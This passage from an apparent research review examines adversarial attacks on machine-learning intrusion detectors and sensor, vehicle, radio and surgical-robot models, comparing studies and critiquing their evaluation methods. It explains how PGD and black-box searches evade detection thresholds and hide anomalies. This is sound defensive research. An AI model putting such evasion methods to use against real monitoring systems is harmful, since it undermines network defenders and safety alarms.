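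Li's program then searched for those derived columns by changing the attacker's columns and recording which others changed. Removing both groups stopped all 180 attack attempts from changing the model's input, but it also lowered accuracy on ordinary traffic by 7 to 14 points. The 180 failures confirm that the program found the derived columns, but they don't prove that an attacker can't affect the remaining columns on a real network, where a different request can bring a different reply.

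### From an altered record back to packets

A record can pass several consistency checks even though no set of packets could have produced it. Suppose a record shows three forward packets totaling 300 bytes, with a shortest packet of 90 bytes and a longest of 150. The average of 100 bytes lies between the two. But the shortest and longest packets add up to 240 bytes, so the third would have to be 60 bytes, which is less than the recorded minimum of 90.

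Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) describe this difficulty in general terms in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*. The problem space contains real objects, such as packets or programs, and the feature space contains the numbers a model receives. A feature mapping φ turns each object z into a row x = φ(z). PGD works in feature space and returns an altered row x′, so the attacker must then find a real object z′ for which φ(z′) = x′. Pierazzi and colleagues call this the inverse feature-mapping problem. It may have no solution or many, and backpropagation usually cannot solve it because operations such as counting packets have no useful gradient.

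They set four conditions for an attack on real objects:

- The attacker has the means to make the change.
- The altered object still does what the original did, which researchers can check with automated tests.
- The object looks genuine to a person who inspects it.
- The change survives ordinary processing, such as a tool that strips unused code from a program.

Changing an object to alter one feature usually alters others, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. In the invented flow, doubling the forward bytes also raised the bytes per second and the average packet size. Side effects can cancel out the attacker's gain or move the row outside the epsilon ball. Pierazzi and colleagues therefore consider a limit on feature-space distance less relevant to attacks on real objects.

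Attacks are still possible under these demanding conditions. In experiments on about 170,000 Android apps, Pierazzi and colleagues automatically altered malicious apps to evade a well-known malware classifier and a hardened version of it. Altering an app took a few minutes on average.

The flow studies discussed here alter records instead of packets, so their scores measure how a model responds to changed numbers. Atif and Ali allow changes to 23 of 29 columns and, among other rules, keep retransmitted bytes from exceeding total bytes, but they say they do not guarantee that an attacker could produce the resulting flows. Zaro gives the same warning.

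### Two neural detectors under five attacks

Zaro used CIC-IDS2017, a popular benchmark with five days of captured traffic. Other researchers had found errors in how the original release constructed and labelled its flows, so Zaro started from a corrected version. Removing about 385,000 rows, nearly all duplicates, left 1.7 million flows. Zaro also dropped addresses, ports and timestamps, which can reveal the label without describing the traffic's behaviour.

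The study compares four detectors. Random Forest and XGBoost combine many decision trees. The other two are neural networks. The 1D-CNN applies small filters along each row, and the FT-Transformer uses attention to relate the columns to one another. Each detector raises an alarm when its score passes a threshold, which Zaro set so that about 1% of harmless flows would trigger an alarm. On a network with a million harmless flows a day, that is about 10,000 false alarms. Without a fixed rate, a detector could reach 100% detection by flagging everything.

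With no attack, every detector caught at least 99.9% of malicious flows. Zaro then altered these flows with five methods. The first moved each column up or down by ε at random. The second and third, FGSM and ten-step PGD, ran on a separate neural network, and Zaro tested the resulting flows on the four detectors. The fourth, white-box PGD, ran directly on the two neural detectors. The fifth was a black-box search that needs only the detector's score. It makes two passes through the 42 columns in random order, tries moving each one by ε in either direction, and keeps a change if it lowers the score.

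The table shows the percentage of malicious flows that the neural detectors still caught, averaged over five runs with different random seeds. Budgets are again in standard deviations of the logarithms, so 0.5 is a large change.

| Attack | 1D-CNN, ε = 0.2 | 1D-CNN, ε = 0.5 | FT-Transformer, ε = 0.2 | FT-Transformer, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random signs | 99.9 | 96.7 | 99.7 | 98.8 |
| FGSM, transferred | 99.7 | 78.9 | 99.6 | 97.3 |
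| PGD, transferred | 99.7 | 75.8 | 99.7 | 97.4 |
| PGD, white-box | 97.0 | 22.0 | 98.7 | 82.4 |
| Black-box search | 90.9 | 18.7 | 94.6 | 66.7 |

At ε = 0.5, random changes lowered the 1D-CNN's detection rate by about three points, while white-box PGD with the same budget lowered it by 78, so the direction of the change mattered far more than its size. PGD lost most of its effect when it used another network's gradients. But an attacker without the weights can still do great damage if the detector reveals its scores, as in the black-box search. Zaro notes that deployed detectors usually reveal less than that.

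The exact figures are uncertain. Under the black-box search at ε = 0.5, the 1D-CNN's detection rate ranged from 7.1% to 31.5% across the five seeds. The random split also helped the detectors, because nearly identical flows from one attack session could appear in both the training and the test set. When Zaro trained on earlier flows and tested on later ones, the 1D-CNN's lowest detection rate at budgets up to 0.2 was 80.3%, down from 90.9% with the random split.

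The table also fails a standard check, that a white-box attack should beat a black-box one. At ε = 0.2, the black-box search reduced the 1D-CNN's detection to 90.9%, while white-box PGD reduced it only to 97.0%. The attacks ran on different samples, with 14,642 flows per seed for PGD and 2,253 for the search. Judging by the sample sizes, botnet and web-attack flows, on which the neural detectors were least robust, made up about 11% of the search's sample but less than 2% of PGD's.

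That difference in the samples could explain part of the gap. But the search also beat PGD on the FT-Transformer, by 16 points at ε = 0.5, so PGD was probably not at full strength with ten steps. The paper does not give the step size, so readers cannot tell whether PGD could cross the ball. Running both attacks on the same flows, and PGD with more steps, would show how much each cause contributes to the gap.

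### Records that do not add up

Zaro also checked eight formulas that CICFlowMeter uses to compute columns such as bytes per second. All eight held for every unaltered test flow. After the attacks, on average, each formula failed for between 74% and 93% of the altered flows, a range that includes attacks with ε as small as 0.05. A sign step changes the bytes, the duration and the rate separately, so the formula linking them holds afterwards only by coincidence.

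To see whether the detectors had been fooled only by impossible rows, Zaro repeated the attacks and recomputed the derived columns after every step. The figures are again detection rates in per cent:

| Detector | Lowest at ε up to 0.2, no repair | Lowest at ε up to 0.2, repaired | Black-box search at ε = 0.5, no repair | Black-box search at ε = 0.5, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random Forest | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.7 |
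| XGBoost | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 99.4 |
| 1D-CNN | 90.9 | 94.3 | 18.7 | 20.7 |
| FT-Transformer | 94.6 | 93.2 | 66.7 | 65.6 |

None of the changes at ε = 0.5 was statistically significant, and Zaro concludes that repair does not systematically weaken the attack. The 1D-CNN is a partial exception at the smaller budgets, where its share of missed flows fell by more than a third, from 9.1% to 5.7%.

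This is very different from the botnet dataset with 360 relations, on which CAPGD found no valid adversarial rows. Zaro's eight formulas give exact values, so the program can always recompute a column to satisfy them. They cover only some of the ways a record can be impossible. The invented record with three packets would satisfy a formula for the average packet size and pass Zaro's separate check that each average lies between its minimum and maximum.

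### Trees and their missing gradient

A decision tree applies a series of tests to a flow, such as whether it has more than 5,000 forward bytes, and ends at a leaf that holds a score. Random Forest averages the scores of many trees, while XGBoost adds up the scores of trees trained one after another to correct earlier errors. In both, the score changes only when a column's value crosses a threshold, and then it jumps. The slope is therefore zero almost everywhere, so PGD has no direction to follow.

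One workaround is to estimate each slope by making a small change to a column and measuring the effect:

slope of column j ≈ (loss after raising column j by h − original loss) / h.

The ZOO attack estimates slopes with finite differences. If a flow has 4,000 forward bytes and the tree's threshold is 5,000, adding 10 bytes doesn't change the tree's output, so the estimated slope is zero.

Rajhans and Khawarey compared ZOO with Square Attack, which randomly changes groups of inputs and keeps the changes that raise the loss. They scored both with their Robustness Index, the average accuracy over budgets from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations. The phishing data describe web pages, and the other three datasets contain network flows.

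| Dataset | XGBoost, no attack | XGBoost, finite differences | XGBoost, random search | Random Forest, finite differences | Random Forest, random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.362 | 0.915 | 0.793 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.299 | 0.806 | 0.184 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.460 | 0.679 | 0.482 |
| HIKARI-2021 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.438 | 0.654 | 0.492 |

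If tested only with ZOO, which uses finite differences, XGBoost would look almost perfectly robust on three of the four datasets, but random search shows that it is not. ZOO also had the larger query budget, with 980 queries per record at each ε on the phishing data, compared with 150 for random search. Rajhans and Khawarey found a similar gap between the two attacks on XGBoost when they repeated the experiment with five seeds. ZOO worked better against Random Forest, probably because averaging many trees replaces a few large jumps in the model's output with many small ones.

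Giving ZOO more queries did not help on the phishing data, where XGBoost's index stayed at 0.920 whether the attack took 20 steps or 200. Rajhans and Khawarey conclude that the failure is intrinsic to the trees' flat surface. However, they varied the number of steps and the share of columns tested, not the width of the test change. A change as wide as ε would cross many more thresholds. Zaro's black-box search does something close to this by moving each column by the full budget.

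A search that changes one column at a time can miss an adversarial example, even when the changes are large. Suppose a tree gives a score of −1 if two standardised columns are both above 0.4, and +1 otherwise, and the detector flags positive scores. A malicious flow starts at (0, 0), and the attacker may change each column by up to 0.5. Raising either column alone leaves the score at +1, so a search that tests one column at a time makes no progress. A random search that moves each column to its upper or lower limit with equal probability succeeds in one attempt in four on average. An exact search divides the box at the thresholds and checks all four regions.

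Real ensembles have too many regions to list, but a solver can rule out most of them without checking each one. Following earlier work by Alex Kantchelian and colleagues, Zaro wrote the problem as a mixed-integer program, a set of equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. Yes/no variables record which side of each threshold the altered flow falls on. The constraints keep these answers consistent and the flow inside the box. The solver then looks for a combination of leaves whose total score is below the alarm threshold. If it proves that none exists, no attack within the same limits can hide that flow.

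This gives a guaranteed minimum for detection, whereas an ordinary attack gives only an upper estimate. On up to 200 flows per attack family and seed, the results were as follows:

| Budget | Random Forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.2 | 99.8% to 99.9% | 100.0% |
| ε = 0.5 | 98.8% to 99.3% | 99.3% to 99.7% |

The lower end of each range counts only flows for which the solver proved that no evasion exists. Across all runs, the solver found 55 confirmed evasions and left 49 flows undecided.

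### Why the studies of trees disagree

Zaro's trees withstood an exact search, while random search badly damaged the trees of Rajhans and Khawarey. The strength of the attack cannot explain this, because an exact search finds everything that a random search could find within the same limits. The limits and the scoring were different:

| | Rajhans and Khawarey | Zaro |
|---|---|---|
| Columns the attack may change | all | 42 of 82 |
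| Unit of ε | standard deviations of raw values | standard deviations of logarithms |
| Largest ε | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Rules | none | observed ranges, whole-number counts, ordered minimum, average and maximum |
| Records attacked | harmless and malicious | malicious only |
| Score | average accuracy over all budgets | detection at 1% false alarms |

The columns that each attack could change are a likely cause. Zaro suspects, but did not test, that the trees rely heavily on replies and TCP flags, which the attack could not change. In the UNSW-NB15 experiment, the attack could change every column, including the protocol, service and connection state. Rajhans and Khawarey had encoded these three as numbers, so the attack could give a flow a protocol value halfway between those of two real protocols.

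The unit of ε affects which of a tree's thresholds an attacker can reach. A small flow can grow far more when ε is measured in standard deviations of the raw values than when it is measured on a log scale. Taking logarithms leaves the tree's splits essentially unchanged, because a tree uses only the order of the values in a column.

The scores also measure different errors. HIKARI-2021 had equal numbers of harmless and malicious flows in this experiment, so an attack that hid every malicious flow would lower accuracy only to about 50%. XGBoost's average of 0.438 is lower, so the attack must also have caused false alarms on harmless flows, which Zaro does not count. Zaro's alarm thresholds were also probably low, because the trees separated the two classes almost perfectly before the attack. To avoid an alarm, an attacker would then have to make a malicious flow look very harmless, not just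 more likely harmless than malicious.

These differences are enough to explain how both results can be correct, but not how much each difference contributes. Repeating Zaro's exact search with all 82 columns free would isolate the effect of the column list. Neither study supports a general claim that tree-based detectors are robust or fragile.

Raj and colleagues report an even steeper drop. Their Random Forest correctly classified 99.98% of flows in a smart-device traffic dataset, but only 26.8% after FGSM altered the flows to fool a neural network, with a budget of 0.01 standard deviations. In Zaro's study, transferred FGSM had no visible effect on Random Forest even with a budget of 0.5.

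Harmless flows make up 26.9% of Raj and colleagues' test set, so a model that called every flow harmless would get almost exactly the reported accuracy. Its F1 score, weighted by class size, would be about 0.11, which also matches the reported score. The small change therefore seems to have made the model assign nearly every flow to one class.

The columns may again be the explanation. Raj and colleagues let the adversarial attack change all 30 columns, including an identifier for the flow, the ports and the timestamp. In a recorded experiment, each network attack runs at particular times, and a forest can learn those times instead of the attack's behaviour. If the timestamps had a standard deviation of one day, ε = 0.01 would shift them by about 14 minutes, which might be enough to move a flow out of its attack's time window. Zaro's detectors had no timestamps to learn from.

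Raj and colleagues recommend their neural network over Random Forest for deployment. The network kept 95.5% accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.01 and 85.4% under a 40-step PGD that could travel ten times the budget. Zaro found instead that both tree models were more robust than both neural models. Before choosing a detector based on either result, a defender would need to know whether the attack could change the columns the model depends on.

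The broadest comparison of transfer attacks is *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, 2026), which ran eight attacks, including PGD, against one neural network and tested the altered flows on fifteen detection models. On average, the models classified 41% of the altered flows as normal. An ensemble trained on adversarial flows reduced this to 3%, but the test flows were built to fool the original network, not the ensemble. In Zaro's experiment at ε = 0.5, the 1D-CNN missed 24% of flows under transferred PGD and 81% when the attacker could query its scores.

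Alatawi gives this ensemble a "Robustness Index" of 0.98. The index rises with correct classification on a test set that includes adversarial flows and falls with successful evasion. Rajhans and Khawarey use the same name for an average of accuracies. They report a similar value, 0.980, for XGBoost on phishing data, but the attack in that test did not work.

### Robustness and attacks of a new kind

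Some researchers use altered copies of known attacks as stand-ins for attacks that nobody has seen before. Zaro planned to do the same and added a test with truly unfamiliar attacks just to confirm that the stand-ins were realistic. The test showed that they were not, and this finding became the main subject of the paper.

Zaro removed one attack family at a time from the training data, retrained every detector, and measured how many flows from the missing family each one caught. The families were denial of service, distributed denial of service, port scans, password guessing, botnets and web attacks. The first column below gives the lowest percentage of altered known attacks detected at budgets up to 0.2, and the other columns give the percentage detected for unseen families.

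| Detector | Altered known attacks | Unseen families, average | Unseen port scans | Unseen password guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random Forest | 99.7 | 76.2 | 48.1 | 57.3 |
| XGBoost | 99.7 | 40.2 | 9.7 | 4.2 |
| 1D-CNN | 90.9 | 25.8 | 5.8 | 0.0 |
| FT-Transformer | 94.6 | 22.8 | 6.9 | 2.3 |

The two tree models were equally robust to altered attacks, but Random Forest caught almost twice as many unseen attacks as the other. Among the neural detectors, the more robust one did slightly worse on unseen families. Both tree models were more robust than both neural detectors and also did better on unseen families, but with only four detectors that could easily be a coincidence.

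An altered flow stays close to the known attack it came from, whereas a new kind of attack may be close to known attacks or far from them. Every detector caught distributed denial-of-service attacks when that family was left out of training, probably because they resemble the ordinary denial-of-service attacks that remained. Some other results depended largely on which flows the detector trained on. The FT-Transformer caught 88.2% of unseen botnet flows with one seed and none with the other four, although each test included only 221 such flows.

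Models that learn only from harmless traffic did no better at the same false-alarm rate. An Isolation Forest caught 10.5% of unseen attacks on average, and an autoencoder caught 4.6%. Harmless traffic includes many odd flows, and an attack has to look stranger than nearly all of them to rank in the top 1%.

Zaro repeated the experiment with three of the detectors on a second dataset, CSE-CIC-IDS2018. The gap was smaller for the tree models, but it appeared for every detector and every seed. XGBoost caught 99.1% of altered known attacks and 71.0% of unseen ones, and the 1D-CNN caught 96.3% and 28.5%.

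## Attacks on sensor readings and other signals over time

Models that use flow records read one row that sums up a whole connection. Other models read measurements in the order they arrive, such as a pump's pressure each second, a Wi-Fi signal or the messages sent inside a car. PGD works on these signals too, but time adds limits on the perturbation. An attacker working live also has to commit to each value before seeing the next one.

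### The window and its limits

The model usually receives a window, which holds the last W readings from each of C channels. The perturbation δ is a table of the same shape, and δ at time t in channel c is the change to that one reading. A minute of data from five sensors, at one reading per second, contains 300 numbers. An image attack would treat them as 300 separate pixels and could produce a signal that no sensor would ever record. Four kinds of limit help to prevent this:

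| Limit | Example |
|---|---|
| Size of each change, at most ε for that channel | a pressure reading may shift by up to 0.6 bar |
| Difference between neighbouring changes, at most r | the shift may grow or shrink by up to 0.2 bar per second |
| Channels out of reach, where δ is always 0 | a sensor on a separate cable |
| Physical relation between channels | the flow into a pipe junction equals the sum of the two flows out |

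The second limit often applies to the altered signal. Suppose a temperature cannot change by more than 0.8 degrees per second and is already rising by 0.5. The perturbation can then rise by at most 0.3 degrees per second or fall by at most 1.3.

*Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) defines a similar attacker for security telemetry, called Shadow-Jitter. At each time step, the norm of the perturbation is at most ε. The attacker controls at most a share κ of the channels, can delay a reading by up to a fixed number of steps, and can poison a limited share of the historical logs. The definition doesn't limit how much the perturbation can change between time steps, so the perturbation on a channel can jump from +ε to −ε in one step. Delays need a different search method from PGD, because a delay is a whole number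 of time steps and has no gradient.

The definition gives no values for these limits. The paper's abstract reports a false-positive rate of 1.8% and a recall of 96.1% on a public dataset of smart-device traffic, but it states no attack budget, so these figures don't measure robustness at any particular ε. The paper also proves that manipulation changes the false-positive rate by at most the total variation distance between the original and altered harmless telemetry. That distance can reach its maximum of 1 even when ε is tiny. For example, if every reading is a whole number, adding 0.01 to each one makes the distance 1, because the original and altered data no longer share any values.

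### Projecting onto several limits

Each limit has a simple projection. For the size limit, it clips each change. If two neighbouring changes differ by more than r, the projection moves each towards the other by half of the excess, which gives the nearest valid pair. Alternating projections apply these corrections in turn and repeat them until all the limits hold.

Suppose three successive readings have changes of (0.9, 0, −0.3), with ε = 0.6 and r = 0.2:

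| Operation | Changes to the three readings |
|---|---|
| Clip to ±0.6 | (0.6, 0, −0.3) |
| Correct readings 1 and 2 | (0.4, 0.2, −0.3) |
| Correct readings 2 and 3 | (0.4, 0.05, −0.15) |
| Correct readings 1 and 2 | (0.325, 0.125, −0.15) |
| Correct readings 2 and 3 | (0.325, 0.0875, −0.1125) |
| After many rounds | (0.3, 0.1, −0.1) |

The second correction breaks the limit that the first restored, but by less each round. If the limits are convex and at least one perturbation satisfies them all, the process converges to a valid point, though not necessarily the nearest one. Here the nearest valid point is (0.4, 0.2, 0), which is 0.62 from the start, while the process reaches one 0.64 away. It misses the nearest point because the clip removed 0.3 from the first reading before the other corrections could spread it over its neighbours.

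Correcting the neighbours first would give the nearest point in this example, but that order can fail when one reading is fixed. Dykstra's algorithm finds the nearest point in general by storing what each projection removed and adding it back before repeating that projection.

A linear relation between channels also fits this scheme. At the pipe junction, the change to flow A must equal the sum of the changes to flows B and C, so an attempted change of (0.3, 0, 0) projects to (0.2, 0.1, 0.1). If the attacker cannot alter C, alternating between projecting onto the relation and resetting C's change to 0 converges to (0.15, 0.15, 0). This is the valid point nearest to the attempted change. Alternating projections always converge to the nearest valid point when every limit is a linear equation. Non-linear relations are usually not convex, so the method may fail to converge to a valid point.

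The sign step works poorly with limits on how fast a signal can change. If the gradient alternates in sign along the signal, the step moves neighbouring readings in opposite directions, and the projection then removes most of the change. An attacker can avoid this by perturbing a quantity that automatically produces a smooth signal.

### Physical limits in two experiments

Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) attacked the predictions a self-driving car makes about where nearby vehicles will go. An attacker can drive in a way that makes these predictions wrong. Their PGD attack changed the attacking car's acceleration by up to 2 m/s² and the curvature of its path by up to 0.05 per metre, rather than changing the recorded positions directly. A motion model converted these inputs into positions, and the attack backpropagated through that model.

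They tested Trajectron++, a widely used prediction model, on 1,024 left turns that 16 people had made in a driving simulator. The model received 1.2 seconds of movement and predicted the next 1.2 seconds. Each altered position had to stay within 0.9 m of the original, so that a car 1.7 m wide would remain in a lane 3.5 m wide. These are the results when the attacker maximised the average prediction error:

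| What the attack changed | Average prediction error | Average acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.115 m | 0.5 m/s² |
| Positions | 4.045 m | 53.4 m/s² |
| Positions, with limits taken from the data | 3.073 m | 49.4 m/s² |
| Acceleration and curvature | 1.030 m | 1.7 m/s² |
| The same, with the future path also limited | 0.250 m | 0.9 m/s² |

The first attack needed accelerations of more than five times gravity and turns with a radius of about 5 cm. The second was meant to keep speeds and accelerations within a normal range, so its limits evidently had little effect in this test. The last attack had to leave the driver able to complete the original left turn, because if the perturbed past made the turn impossible, a prediction that the car would not turn would be correct.

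The drop from 1.030 m to 0.250 m may partly reflect a weaker search. With the future path limited, the largest displacement in the observed positions averaged only 0.15 m of the 0.9 m allowed. Schumann and colleagues kept positions within bounds by adding a penalty and halving the whole step whenever a position went too far. One position near its limit can therefore slow changes to all the others, whereas a projection would correct only the part that broke the limit.

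*Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (Gopalakrishnan and Hailes, 2025) builds physical limits into the projection instead. People moving through a room change how Wi-Fi signals travel, and a model can use those changes to recognise an activity or identify a person. In NTU-Fi, one of the datasets, each window contains 250 time steps at 114 radio frequencies on three antennas, or 85,500 values.

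The attack used Auto-PGD in an l2 ball, with 100 steps and five random starts. Its constrained version processed each perturbation in four stages. It spread the change across neighbouring frequencies, smoothed it over time, mixed it across the antennas to match their usual correlation, and scaled it back to the ball. A small penalty also discouraged windows that differed statistically from the originals. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over five models and four budgets:

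| Dataset and task | Unconstrained | Constrained |
|---|---|---|
| NTU-Fi, activity | 53.5 | 27.1 |
| CSI-Bench, activity | 75.4 | 19.3 |
| NTU-Fi, identity | 8.2 | 7.0 |
| CSI-Bench, identity | 2.2 | 5.4 |

Gopalakrishnan and Hailes conclude that unconstrained attacks greatly overestimate the real danger. Some overestimate is plausible for activity recognition, but its size is uncertain because their smoothing operator is not a true projection. A projection leaves a valid point unchanged, but smoothing further flattens a signal that is already smooth. With weights of ¼, ½ and ¼, for example, a single spike of height 1 falls to 0.5 after one pass and to 0.375 after two. Auto-PGD applies the operator twice in most steps, so a pattern found early is smoothed many times. The attack could instead optimize an unsmoothed perturbation and, at each step, give the model a copy smoothed once.

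The last row of the table also points to a search problem, because adding constraints cannot help a complete search.

Another possible explanation for the gap between the two tasks is that the attacks had different goals. The attack on activity recognition succeeded if it caused any wrong label, while the attack on identification had to produce a chosen person's label. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes describe identification as inherently resistant, but running the same untargeted attack on both tasks would test that claim more fairly.

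### Forecasts and anomaly detectors

Many sensor models return a number instead of a label, so the attacker needs a different loss. For a forecast, the loss is usually the distance between the predicted and actual values. An attacker who wants to push an electricity forecast too high could maximise the forecast itself.

Schumann and colleagues add an objective for hiding a collision. One part of the loss moves the attacker's future path towards the self-driving car, and the other keeps the car's prediction close to the one it would have made without the attack. An attack that maximised the prediction error could produce a harmless mistake, such as predicting a turn that never happens.

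Anomaly detectors often learn only from normal operation. A common design is an autoencoder, a network that compresses a window and then tries to reconstruct it. The anomaly score is the squared reconstruction error,

A(x) = Σ (x − f(x))²,

where f(x) is the reconstruction and the sum runs over all readings and channels. The detector raises an alarm if A exceeds a threshold. An attacker who wants to hide an event minimises A, while one who wants a false alarm maximises it. The update loop stays the same except for the sign of the step.

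Suppose a failing pump in a water plant produces a pressure of 7 bar and the autoencoder reconstructs 5 bar, a typical value. The score is 4, and the alarm threshold is 2.25. An attacker who can change the reading by 0.6 bar lowers it to 6.4 bar. If the reconstruction stays at 5 bar, the score falls to 1.96 and the alarm does not sound.

But the reconstruction usually moves too. If it falls by half as much as the reading, the reconstruction ends at 4.7, the error is 1.7, and the score of 2.89 still triggers the alarm. The attack therefore has to compute the gradient through both x and f(x). In a full window, the attack may do better by changing other readings in ways that raise the reconstruction.

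Moving each reading towards its usual value hides many events without using gradients, and it would also work against a simple pressure alarm. Experiments on plant or spacecraft detectors should use this as a baseline and report how much PGD improves on it. For attacks that cause false alarms, the baseline should be random noise, because noise alone tends to raise the reconstruction error.

Some detectors forecast the next reading and raise an alarm when the actual reading is too far from the forecast. Changing a reading immediately changes the error at that step, and it also changes later forecasts that use the reading as input. For example, reporting a lower pressure can hide a fault for a second but make the next reading look like a sudden jump.

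PGD also needs to start from a nonzero perturbation when the loss is the squared distance between the model's output and its original output. At δ = 0 this loss is at its minimum, so its gradient is zero and PGD can't leave the original signal.

### One reading in many windows

Monitoring systems usually slide the window forward a little at a time. If a window holds ten readings and moves forward one reading at a time, each reading appears in ten windows. Running PGD separately on each window can give the same reading ten different values, although the sensor sends only one.

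A consistent attack applies a single perturbation to the whole recording and, for each reading, adds up the gradients from all the windows that contain it. Suppose a reading appears in three windows, with gradients of +2, −1 and −0.5. Attacking each window separately would raise the reading in the first window and lower it in the other two. The gradients sum to +0.5, so the consistent attack raises the reading in all three, even though this weakens the attack in the last two.

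Overlapping windows make it harder to hide an event than to cause a false alarm. If any alarm brings an operator, an attacker can cause a false alarm by pushing one window's score above the threshold, but has to keep every window's score below it to hide an event. An attack that evades each of ten windows with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, evades all ten only 35% of the time. The true figure would probably be higher because neighbouring windows are similar. An attacker hiding an event should reduce the highest score among the windows, because one window can still raise an alarm when the average score is low.

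The in-vehicle experiment in *SDN-Based False Data Detection With Its Mitigation and Machine Learning Robustness* (Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2025) shows how window-by-window evaluation misses this. The researchers took about 1,904 seconds of messages from a Kia Soul and decoded 20 signals, including engine, steering and brake data. They divided the data into 1,894 ten-second windows, each starting one second after the last. They then randomly chose half of the windows and inserted false values during one second of each. A recurrent neural network, which processes readings in order, classified each window as altered or normal.

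The same second can therefore contain false values in one window and normal values in the next, which could not happen in a single stream of messages. If the windows were also split randomly between training and testing, many test windows shared nine of their ten seconds with a training window, which would inflate the detector's measured accuracy of at least 99%.

Dang and colleagues then attacked the windows that contained false data so that the detector would classify them as normal. They used PGD with ε = 13, 20 steps of size ε/20, and no random start. The l∞ version succeeded on 99% of windows and changed about 18,000 values in each. The l2 version succeeded on 68%. DeepFool, which looks for the smallest successful change, succeeded on 99% with a smaller average l2 change, so the l2 version of PGD was clearly weaker than it could have been.

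An ε of 13 is hard to interpret because Dang and colleagues describe no rescaling after decoding the signals. If the network received the decoded values, the same budget would allow a trivial change of 13 revolutions per minute in engine speed and an absurd change of 13 volts in battery voltage. The l2 averages, about 67 and 78, exceed the attacks' l2 budget of 13, so the column probably lists squared distances.

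### Recorded, live and fixed attacks

Many experiments let the attacker see the complete window before computing any changes. An attacker altering a live signal has already sent the earlier readings and does not know the later ones. At time t, the attacker can optimise only the current change and a plan for future changes, using the signal received so far.

Rate limits seriously restrict an attacker who alters readings live. If the perturbation starts at zero and can grow by at most 0.2 per reading, a shift of 0.6 takes three readings. An attacker with the full recording can start the shift just before an event, but a live attacker may learn of the event too late. The live attacker also has to finish each calculation before the next reading arrives, or hold the signal back and create a delay.

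An attacker can avoid that calculation by using a universal perturbation, a single pattern computed in advance from many example signals and added to every new one. Because the pattern is not adapted to each signal, it usually needs a larger budget to have the same effect.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, tested both kinds of attack on a system that recognises radio transmitters from small manufacturing differences. They recorded ten devices using LoRa, a long-range, low-power radio standard. With a perturbation 40 decibels (dB) weaker than the signal, PGD made two recurrent networks misclassify nearly every packet. One fixed pattern of the same power made one network misclassify about 80% of packets and the other about 60%. The fixed pattern's success rate never rose much above 90%, because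 a strong pattern made the networks attribute every packet to the same device, which was correct for a tenth of them.

Ma and colleagues also simulated the delay a real attacker would face. A LoRa packet begins with eight identical pulses. The attacker uses the first two to detect the packet and then needs up to another millisecond to start transmitting. At the radio settings in the study, a pulse lasts about one millisecond, so the perturbation covers only the last five or six pulses. The late attack was less effective than one covering the whole packet, but more power made it nearly as effective. A pattern sent without synchronisation was less effective still.

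In the hardest test, the attacker had different devices and a different type of network from the target, and the perturbation began late. The model still misclassified 81.7% of packets when the perturbation was 18 dB below the signal. The researchers added the perturbation digitally to the spectrogram, the picture of frequencies over time that the model receives, so this result does not show that the attack works over the air. A real attacker would need a radio wave that produces the same change after the receiver has processed it. Network attackers face the same kind of inverse problem.

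Their printed PGD algorithm also mistakenly computes every gradient at the original signal and clips the total change to the size of one step, which would reduce it to a single-step attack. The experiments used a standard software library, so the error probably did not affect the results.

In the clearest live test, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) attacked three neural networks that turn camera images into movements of surgical robots, as reported in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies*. The robot either removed pieces of foam from artificial tissue or pushed a needle through it. The attacker knew the networks' weights and could alter the video on its way to the robot. Each condition had ten physical trials.

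The experiment compared three attacks: PGD on each frame, a fixed perturbation, and a small network trained beforehand to generate changes that resemble shifts in lighting. For each control network (ACT, Diffusion Policy and π0), the table shows how many of the robot's ten attempts to remove the foam succeeded while the attacker tried to push its movements as far from normal as possible.

| Attack | ACT | Diffusion Policy | π0 | Computing time per frame |
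|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 9 | 7 | none |
| Random noise | 9 | 8 | 6 | 0.1 ms |
| Fixed perturbation | 6 | 5 | 0 | 0.1 ms |
| PGD on each frame | 0 | 0 | 0 | 84 ms to 4.6 s |
| Trained generator | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 to 8 ms |

PGD stopped every attempt, but on the two slower networks it needed three seconds or more per frame. An attacker who could not pause the video could not use it there. Nine students watched recordings of the attacks and pressed a key when something looked wrong. They noticed PGD after 1.8 seconds on average, because it visibly slowed the video, and the fixed perturbation after 6.3 seconds. The generator was fast enough to run live, but its changes were not restricted to PGD's size limit, so its success does not show that a fast attack can match PGD within the same ball.

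Steering the robot was much harder than making it fail its task. When the attacker tried to move one joint in a chosen direction during foam removal, PGD changed that joint's movement by between −1.1% and 0.8% of its original size, where a negative value means the joint moved the wrong way. Robots under this attack still failed at least eight attempts in ten, so a low task success rate is not evidence that the attacker controls the robot.

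PGD also optimised each frame separately, although the robot's movement changes what the camera records next and a small error now may cause a larger one later. An attack optimised across several frames could exploit this, but it would need a model of how the robot and tissue respond.

### Budgets and ordinary sensor noise

Every sensor has some noise, which offers a natural comparison for ε. Testing random noise of the same size as the perturbation is also a standard check on an attack. The studies differ in whether they do either:

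| Study | How it sets the budget | Comparison with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | power relative to the signal | white noise of equal power |
| Jin and colleagues | a limit on the image change, with no value given | random noise, described as imperceptible |
| Gopalakrishnan and Hailes | l2 size relative to the signal | none with measured receiver noise |
| Schumann and colleagues | driving limits and lane width | none with position-tracking noise |
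| Dang and colleagues | 13 in every signal for l∞ | none |

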